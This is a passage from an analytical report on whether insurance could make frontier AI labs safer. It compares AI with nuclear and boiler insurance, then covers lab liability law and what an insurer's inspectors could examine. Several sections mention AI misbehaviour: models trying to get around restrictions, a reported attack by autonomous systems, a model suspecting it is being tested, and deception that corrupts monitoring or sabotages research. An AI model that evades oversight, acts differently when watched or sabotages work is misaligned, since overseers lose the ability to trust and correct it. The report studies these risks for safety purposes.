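The accident rate implied by today's premium depends heavily on the assumptions. If the whole $1.1 million premium is for accidents that each use up the $500 million policy, the implied rate is 1 in 455 a year, close to the 1981 result. If a typical accident costs $71 million, as Three Mile Island did, the rate is 1 in 65. If ANI eventually refunds 70% of the whole premium, as it did for 2008, the operator pays only $330,000, and the rate with a $500 million payout is 1 in 1,515. The premium also has to cover everyday claims,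 lawyers and profit, so the true rate could be lower still.

Insurers also tend to charge extra when they are uncertain. ANI had data on too few accidents to calculate a rate, and relied mainly on what it calls underwriting judgment. A high premium may therefore mean that the underwriters did not know the risk and charged more to be safe.

Experience changes such prices slowly. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an actuarial paper about cover for the plants themselves, gives a formula for adjusting rates to past losses:

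new rate ÷ old rate = (N + Z × A + (1 − Z) × E) ÷ T

N and A are the shares of premiums that went on ordinary losses and very large losses, respectively. E is the share that insurers had expected to go on very large losses, and T is the share they had expected to go on both kinds combined. Z is the weight, between 0 and 1, that they give to their experience of very large losses. Suppose insurers expected to spend 30% of premiums on ordinary losses and 30% on very large ones, and set Z at 0.1. If ordinary losses are as expected and there are no very large ones, the new rate is (30 + 0 + 27) ÷ 60, or 95% of the old one, so the price still mostly reflects the original guess.

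Taken literally, today's premiums clearly overstate the risk of a serious accident. They imply a yearly chance of 1 in 455 for each reactor, or about one accident every five years across the country's 94 operating reactors. At that rate, the country's reactors would have had about nine serious accidents in the more than 4,000 reactor-years they have run since Three Mile Island, but they have had none. Arceneaux and colleagues give a modern estimate of 5 in 1,000 a year for core damage anywhere in the country, or roughly 1 in 19,000 for each reactor.

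For the reactors of the 1970s, 1 in 400 looks like a much better estimate. Engineers had begun to study "precursors", near misses that could have ended in core damage if more had gone wrong. They estimated how likely each one was to have caused core damage and added up the results. An NRC memo (1982) gives one such estimate, between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 reactor-years. It counts a fire at Browns Ferry and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco as well as Three Mile Island.

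INPO objected that this figure was thirty times too high, according to a letter to the NRC (1983). INPO's own figure included reactor-years up to 1982 but added no near misses from 1979 to 1982, and it assumed that repairs made after past accidents would work. It is therefore better read as a forecast of how dangerous the reactors would be after the repairs than as a measure of how dangerous they had been before.

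The NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992), the later check that Trout relies on, also estimated the risk from precursors rather than by counting actual meltdowns. A rough count supports the same conclusion, however. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by 1980. The chance of at least one core-damage accident in that time would have been about 2.5% at the Rasmussen rate and about 71% at a rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years.

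The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because the Rasmussen Report came out before Three Mile Island and the premium study came out after it. Still, liability premiums rose only modestly after the accident, so insurers had probably already been charging for a high risk. They were right to be more cautious than the government's experts. That caution is useful in an insurer, but it doesn't mean they could predict which plant would melt down or why.

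### What did insurers add to regulation?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did most of the work that boiler inspectors had once done for insurers. Nobody can run a commercial reactor without a licence from the NRC. In 1988 it told every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and it imposed further safety measures after Fukushima. American Nuclear Insurers describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

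Plants have become safer under this arrangement. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, reports in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* that every NRC and INPO performance indicator improved over twenty years. In a summary, NEI credits the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and INPO, among other factors, but does not mention insurers.

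It is very hard to tell how much of the credit for plant safety belongs to insurers rather than regulators. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examines whether closer regulatory scrutiny in the 1970s made operating plants safer, and concedes that the available data can't establish cause and effect. If researchers can't isolate the regulator's effect, they are very unlikely to isolate the much smaller effect of ANI's surcharges. The insurers' most valuable contribution was probably NEIL's membership condition, which made it hard for a bad operator to avoid inspection by its peers, though that condition depends on the NRC's insurance rule.

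### How similar is frontier AI?

Like early nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, few past losses to learn from, possible disasters far beyond what insurers could pay for, and a reputation that one accident could ruin for everyone. These similarities are why Trout wants to adapt the nuclear arrangements to AI. But frontier AI lacks much of what made them work:

- Labs have no equivalent of the NRC, which licenses each reactor and can make insurance a condition of running it.
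- Nuclear engineers have an agreed measure of danger, the frequency of core damage, and can estimate it by tracing how pumps, valves and power supplies might fail. Nobody has a comparable measure for an AI model.
- A reactor runs for decades, so an inspector can get to know it. Labs replace their models within months.
- A severe radioactive release has a known source, and victims know which operator to claim against. Harm done with an AI model can be hard to trace.
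- Most utilities were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by sharing safety lessons. Frontier labs compete for the same customers and staff.
- The second layer of cover works because 95 reactors share the bill. Five labs would have to pledge $3 billion each to raise the same $15 billion, and a disaster at one might leave the others less able to pay.

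## What are frontier labs liable for, and what insurance do they carry?

An American AI lab usually has to pay for harm only if victims can prove fault or a defect, and it decides how much insurance to buy. An American nuclear operator must pay for a severe radioactive release even if it was careful, and must carry insurance against that liability. Both differences weaken an insurer's influence over AI labs, because a liability insurer loses money only when its customer owes damages.

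Take an invented lab with a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. Suppose courts would make it pay in only three such disasters out of ten, because victims often could not prove that the lab was careless or that its model was involved. Suppose also that its policy has a limit of $300 million. A new safeguard would halve the chance of disaster:

| Who gains | Expected loss a year | Value of halving the risk |
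|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including victims | $100 million | $50 million |
| Lab and insurer together | $30 million | $15 million |
| Insurer alone | $0.9 million | $0.45 million |

This insurer has little reason to spend a million dollars a year inspecting the lab, although the safeguard is worth fifty times that to the public. Wider liability would raise the figures in the second and third rows, and a higher limit would raise the figure in the third.

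### What American victims have to prove

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The victim has to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Reasonable care is hard to define because labs disagree about which precautions work. A lab's published safety policy can help the victim, because a lab that broke its own rules will struggle to argue that they were unreasonable.

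Proving that a lab caused the harm may be harder. If terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, the lab would argue that the terrorists caused the deaths. Courts can still hold a company liable for failing to guard against a crime it should have foreseen, and labs have written a good deal about what they foresee. Anthropic filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October before selling shares to the public. The prospectus warns that the company's best models could give malicious actors useful help in pursuing dangerous weapons, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that Lucas expects lawyers to cite in litigation (*Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, 2026). The phrase would help show that a disaster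 was foreseeable, but not that Anthropic had been careless.

Victims can also sue under product liability law. A manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took care. For a defective design, though, many courts ask whether a safer one was reasonably available, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent. Courts also haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her son killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning.

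Many large accidents might produce little liability under either theory. American courts generally don't let a business recover purely financial losses from a stranger whose negligence caused them. If an AI coding agent's bug shut down thousands of companies for a day, most of their claims would depend on their contracts, which usually cap what a software company owes. The damage could run to billions of dollars while the lab's insurer paid very little.

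### Laws that widen liability, and bills that shield labs

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has stopped anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Victims still have to prove their case.

The better-known state laws on frontier AI do less for victims. California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law gives injured people a new right to damages. The required reports could still help victims, whose lawyers can compare what a lab promised with what it did.

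By contrast, SB 3444, a bill introduced in Illinois in 2026, proposed to shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. This shield would remove liability for the kind of large accident that Trout expects insurers to work hardest to prevent.

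Congress could override the states, either expanding or limiting labs' liability. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to treat AI systems as products under federal law. Anthropic has since presented lawmakers with its own draft bill on AI safety and security (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*).

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people are less likely to lose control of a model if its developers will withhold it at signs of trouble, whether by choice or because the law requires it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, describes this as a request for mandatory checks and suggests that the company's position on liability may matter most to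 insurers. A law listing the tests a lab must run would make it easier to sue a lab that skipped one, and would give a lab that passed them all a good argument for protection from liability. If legislators made that protection complete, labs that passed would have no liability to insure.

### Europe's new rules

The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence.

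The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. When a case is too technical for the victim to prove without excessive difficulty, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, if the victim shows they are likely. A lab whose model is part of another company's product can be liable as the maker of a component. It can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale if it still controls the product, for example through updates.

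But the directive covers only some of the harm a frontier model might do. Only individuals can claim, so a business can't use it to recover a day's lost trading. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and lost or corrupted personal data. A lab can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. Labs would probably rely on this defence often, since even experts cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

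### What the labs have bought

Labs publish little about their insurance. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*, says OpenAI had secured cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. The cover may have been as high as $300 million, but sources disputed that figure. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by then and faced copyright suits that could cost it billions.

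Anthropic has already had a loss larger than that. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Semafor reported that Anthropic would pay part of this from its own funds, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) confirms from the prospectus that insurance did not cover all of it. More such claims may follow. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the prospectus's statement that how copyright law applies to training "has not been authoritatively resolved".

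This settlement suggests where an insurer would direct its inspectors. An insurer that wanted to avoid another $1.5 billion claim would examine how a lab acquires its training data. That is worth doing, but the authors' suit had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities, and examining training data acquisition would not make a biological attack any less likely.

Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's legal losses. For example, a lab may promise to pay if somebody sues a business customer for copyright infringement over a model's output. An uncapped indemnity has no upper limit, whereas an insurance policy nearly always has one. If a lab has $300 million of cover and its indemnities cost it $1 billion, it must pay at least $700 million itself.

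Directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue the people who run a company, is also getting more expensive, according to Sellers. It could in principle give an insurer influence over the executives who decide whether to release a model, though Trout found that these insurers often do little to prevent misconduct.

Anthropic says that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for catastrophes (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to EconoTimes, the company adds that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Companies have a reason to make such warnings as broad as possible, because investors can't later complain that they weren't told. Still, insurers talked to Trout about covering at most a few hundred million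 dollars of catastrophic AI risk, so the warning is probably accurate.

### Ordinary policies start to exclude AI

Most businesses have never bought AI insurance, but a general liability policy that does not mention AI may pay for an injury that an AI system causes. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional forms that remove this cover for generative AI. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. A third applies to policies that cover products and completed work.

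Insurers can choose whether to add these forms, so their existence doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley drafted one for several kinds of professional and management liability policy that excludes claims arising from any use of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. By September 2026 CSIS was describing the insurance industry as retreating from AI, and in October the chief executive of the broker Marsh warned that AI exclusions could create uncertainty. Insurers are clearly moving towards excluding AI risks, partly because they fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, but these reports don't measure how far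 they have gone.

AI exclusions in customers' insurance policies may increase the labs' exposure. A company that has lost its AI cover has more reason to demand an indemnity from the lab that supplies its model, and a lab competing for customers may agree.

### Who buys the new AI policies?

Several insurers and start-ups now sell the AI cover that other insurers are removing from their policies. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. A company that sells fraud-detection software, for example, can promise its customers a maximum error rate, and Munich Re pays if the software does worse. Its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, which once sent inspectors into boilers, now sells AI liability insurance to small businesses.

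Armilla, a Canadian company that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, tests an AI system before insuring it and covers losses if the system's performance later deteriorates. For example, the policy may pay if a support chatbot answers correctly 95% of the time in Armilla's test but later falls to 85%, and customers lose money as a result. Testudo, another start-up in the Lloyd's market, insures businesses against lawsuits over the generative AI they use.

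The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, comes closest to Hartford's original method. It publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, has agents tested against it, and arranges insurance for companies that meet it. One early customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents.

Most buyers of these policies use AI or build products on it. They rarely train frontier models, so their insurers test a finished chatbot or agent and have no reason to visit the lab that trained the underlying model. Such a test doesn't cover the lab's security against theft, its internal use of unreleased models, or its decisions about what to train next.

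These insurers could still put some indirect pressure on labs. If Armilla or its rivals found that agents built on one lab's model failed much more often than others, they could charge more to insure those agents or refuse to cover them, and the lab would lose sales. This would mostly reward reliability in everyday use, and a model that answers customers' questions correctly might be just as good at helping a terrorist.

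### How much is a discount worth to a lab?

The premiums that insurers quoted to Trout were 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a frontier lab $120 million to $200 million a year, if insurers were willing to offer it. A 20% discount for passing the insurers' safety inspections would save the lab $24 million to $40 million a year.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $183 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in the value of the whole year's discount in three to five hours. The discount is also tiny compared with the $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in its S-1 filing (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*).

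A comparison with the cost of a delayed release is more useful, because an inspector's most valuable advice might be to wait. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its evaluations show a need for more testing, and that this could damage its competitive position. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 5%, and that half of the extra revenue would go on running it. Each week of delay then costs:

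$16.8 billion ÷ 13 weeks × 5% × ½ = about $32 million

On these invented but moderate assumptions, the discount pays for five to nine days of delay a year. A lab that releases several models a year could use that up on the first one. Four weeks of delay would cost about $130 million. For a 20% discount to pay for that, the policy would need a limit of around $8 billion, assuming the premium is 8% of the limit. Nobody has reported cover of that size for a lab.

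The calculation leaves out some reasons to wait. Some of the revenue may be delayed rather than lost, and the extra tests may prevent a disaster that would cost the lab far more than its premium. But these reasons apply whether or not the lab has insurance, and the discount adds very little to them.

Refusing cover could matter much more, as it did for Hartford's boiler owners and for nuclear operators. If a lab could not release a model without insurance, an insurer's refusal would cost the lab about $32 million a week, on the same assumptions, until it fixed the problem. At present, a lab mostly needs insurance because business customers require their suppliers to carry it, often with only a few million dollars of cover.

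### Paying for losses without an insurer

A rich lab can also pay its own claims, which is called self-insurance. Semafor reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, because insurers would not fully cover them. A year later, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, enough to pay its settlement with authors more than 80 times.

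With that much money, buying $2 billion of cover can look like a poor deal. Suppose the lab believes there is a 2% chance each year of a claim that would use up the whole policy. Its expected loss is $40 million a year, but at 8% of the limit the premium is $160 million, so the lab saves an average of $120 million a year by not insuring. The laundry owner in the earlier example bought insurance because a burst boiler could ruin him, but a $2 billion claim would cost Anthropic only 1.5% of what it has on hand.

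Insurance would be more useful for losses large enough to threaten the lab, perhaps tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, but insurers don't offer nearly that much coverage. Victims of such a disaster might not get the $131 billion either. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at about $800 billion, so suppliers might be claiming the same money just as customers were leaving.

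One safety advantage of self-insurance is that a lab that pays its own claims has more reason to be careful than one whose insurer pays, at least for losses it can afford. But a self-insured lab has no outsider with money at stake who can insist on inspecting it.

A captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, is a more formal version of the same thing. The lab pays premiums to its captive, which builds up a reserve and pays claims from it. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had discussed setting one up. Any inspectors the captive sent would work for a company the lab controls, and the lab's own money would cover any claims they failed to prevent.

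Buying reinsurance for the captive's larger losses can restore some outside scrutiny, because the reinsurer risks its own money and so has a reason to send inspectors before agreeing to a price. A lab that found the inspectors too demanding could drop the reinsurance and leave the whole risk with the captive, unless the law required cover from an insurer the lab did not own.

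## What would an insurer inspect at an AI lab, and could it judge what it found?

A boiler inspector looked for a short list of known faults and had a fair idea of the damage each could cause. At a frontier AI lab, an inspector would examine how the lab protects its models from theft, what the models can do, how well its safeguards stop misuse, how it monitors the models its own staff use, what has already gone wrong, and who can stop a release. Outside evaluators have recently examined most of these at one lab or another, so there is some evidence about what an insurer could learn.

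### A visit to the lab

An insurer would first inspect a lab's defenses against theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the lab's safeguards. An inspector would ask who and what can copy the weights, check the access logs, and hire penetration testers, who try to break in with the lab's permission. The testers should try the training systems as well as the product that customers use. Brundage and colleagues warn that a lab can guard its public service well and leave its training systems exposed, and they note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. A successful test break-in is good evidence that security is weak, but a failed one is weaker evidence that security is strong, because a government's hackers have more time and skill than hired testers. Neither result shows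 what a thief would do with the weights.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to measure. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR (2026) could not set a limit. It still thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. Capability tests are most useful to an insurer when the model fails them, provided the testers tried hard to make it succeed. If the model passes, it could help someone do harm, but the test doesn't show how many people will try.

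Labs try to stop such people by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Testers need to be able to switch the classifiers off to see what protection they add. They can also measure how long a skilled person takes to get past the classifiers. This comes closer to predicting harm than a capability test does, because it imitates what a criminal would do. But the result holds only for the set-up the testers attacked, and a lab can change the risk without changing the model, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool.

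An inspector who looked only at products would also miss the models that staff use before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and would like to do this earlier testing itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the example is strong.

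In the pilot exercise reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" in which a model works through a problem before answering. An inspector could also stage bad behaviour and count how often the lab's monitoring system catches it. This would give the insurer a detection rate, but only for the kinds of bad behaviour the inspector thought to stage.

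Incident records are the nearest thing a lab has to a claims history. Nuclear engineers learned a lot from near misses, and AI labs have them too, such as when a model tries to get around a restriction and fails. But a lab with a long list of incidents may be careless, or it may just be looking harder than its rivals. The same ambiguity arose when the share of boiler defects that Hartford's inspectors called dangerous tripled in two years. An insurer that charged more for every recorded incident would also encourage labs to record fewer.

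Finally, the inspector would ask who can stop a release. The evidence includes the lab's release checklist, records of who approved each model and who objected, and interviews with staff about whether they follow the written procedure. The best evidence would be a case in which an objection delayed a release. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could confirm that a lab followed its own release rule for a particular model. The auditors would still have to decide whether the rule was strict enough, and no record of past AI accidents shows which rules work.

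### AIUC-1 and what it leaves out

The most developed standard tied to insurance is AIUC-1, which Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched for AI agents in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. It compares the standard to SOC 2, an audit report that software companies show customers to prove they handle data properly.

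According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC-1's security controls include tests against prompt injection, and its reliability controls include tests for made-up answers and unauthorized actions. The accountability controls cover whether the company has a plan for AI failures and whether named people approve important decisions. The society controls include guardrails against using the agent for cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, says that each requirement maps to an existing standard and that AIUC-1 adds what those standards lack on agents.

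To certify an agent, testers attack it and an auditor checks the company's policies and processes. The standards body BSI does the audit, as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains. Certification improves on the questionnaires that cyber insurers relied on, because testers try to make the agent fail.

AIUC-1 is a standard for organizations that deploy agents, so a lab could have its customer-service agent certified without showing anyone how it trained the underlying model or how it would notice an unreleased successor sabotaging the lab's research. The standard gives an insurer a reasonable way to inspect everyday risks, but inspecting a frontier lab would require a different one.

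### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues outline an audit of frontier AI labs in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine the whole company, and they define four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost figures are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden training runs, any deliberate concealment |
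| 2: moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new ways of evading the checks |

At level 1, auditors test one system and mostly take the lab's word for everything else. At level 2, they repeat some of the lab's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. At level 3, they can look at anything and see major decisions as the lab makes them. At level 4, they use methods from arms control, including short-notice inspections and tamper-evident records of what the lab's computers have been doing.

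In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the peak of current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. They thought that level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if investment began soon. (Their many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would get some of the work.)

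An insurer could probably afford a thorough audit. If it earned $18 million to $30 million a year on a $300 million policy and spent half of that on inspection, as boiler insurers did, it would have $9 million to $15 million, which is more than these estimates for any level. But a limit that low gives the insurer little reason to spend the money, so it might inspect labs lightly even though it could afford a better audit.

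The lower levels may also suit an insurer better than they suit the public. They can catch honest mistakes but probably not fraud. Undetected fraud matters less to an insurer than to the victims, because the insurer can refuse to pay a lab that lied to it.

### How much labs now let outsiders see

In the autumn of 2026, two labs began admitting embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. None of these assessors works for an insurer, but the terms they got are the best guide to what an insurer could ask for.

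On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, but METR can then tell readers that Anthropic required a removal and whether its findings depended on the removed information.

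These terms are better than the ones METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review came out five days after the announcement but under an older agreement. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to stop publication altogether, though it removed nothing.

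OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

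*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the terms of its assessment in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They will see at least one internal-only model, transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

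Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

Critics think this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, and Transluce agrees that its access doesn't match that description. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, which staff use to message each other. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't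 approved in advance and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Those conversations matter to an insurer because staff know which procedures people skip. A boiler inspector would have found fewer holes if the owner had decided which plates he could tap. Unlike Transluce, an insurer could refuse cover until the lab grants access, although this would only work on a lab that needed the cover.

### The private version of a risk report

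METR's work at Anthropic includes a case in which access changed a conclusion. In its public risk report for August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. The size of the speedup mattered because the company uses faster progress as an early warning of danger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate. Its central figure was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

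The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording gave a reassuring answer to a question that was still open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold already. An insurer that read only the public report would have had no reason to suspect this.

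METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Changing one assumption about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks moved the main estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Even a competent inspector with good access therefore produced a wide range for the speed of improvement, which is easier to measure than danger.

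Outsiders can't check METR's work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. When the chair of a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to hand over the full report but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

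An insurer could use its findings without publishing them. But it would have to persuade reinsurers to share the risk, and they would want to see the evidence. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, so a lab might well accept an inspector from one insurer but refuse inspectors from the reinsurers.

### Why the findings are hard to judge

An AI model, unlike a boiler, might behave better when it is being inspected. In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its developers intend (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. But it makes good behaviour in such tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because the testers have few cases in which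 the model didn't suspect it was being tested.

Inspectors can partly get around this by studying what models did in ordinary work, where there was no test to suspect. That is one reason transcripts and monitoring records from inside the lab are valuable, and why an inspector who can only question a finished model is at a disadvantage.

Another difficulty is that insurers usually write policies for a year, and a lab can release several models in that time. Anthropic's risk report for February 2026 dealt with Claude Opus 4.6. A policy written that month would still have been in force when METR tested Mythos 5 in June and when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. A clause could solve this by suspending cover for each new model until somebody has inspected it. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Such a clause would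 give the insurer a say when it matters most, but it would also mean inspecting several models a year, some of them before they are publicly announced.

Few people can inspect a frontier AI lab. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have six members each, and an insurer would hire from the same small pool of people as the labs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That money could train more inspectors, but the same announcement says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

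The deepest problem is turning a finding into a probability of loss. Take an insurer that wants to know the yearly chance that a terrorist attack made with a lab's model uses up its $300 million policy. A simple estimate multiplies three things:

yearly chance = serious attempts a year × chance that the safeguards fail × chance that the model's help makes the attack succeed

Suppose the insurer's experts estimate that there are between 0.1 and 1 serious attempts a year, that the safeguards fail between 5% and 20% of the time, and that the model's help is decisive between 1% and 20% of the time. These ranges are invented, but they are not especially wide. The lowest values give a 1 in 20,000 chance of a loss each year and the highest give 1 in 25, so the expected loss is between $15,000 and $12 million a year.

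Suppose that excellent inspectors establish that the safeguards fail exactly 10% of the time. The yearly chance is then between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, so the inspection has narrowed an 800-fold range to a 200-fold one. The remaining uncertainty is about terrorists and biology, which inspecting the lab won't resolve.

Cyber insurers also have trouble pricing each firm's risk, but they have thousands of claims to work from, which a frontier AI insurer would not. A frontier AI insurer could still turn away the worst labs, as Hartford refused to insure bad boilers, but it could not set a discount that reflects the value of a slightly better safeguard.

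### What driverless cars have that labs lack

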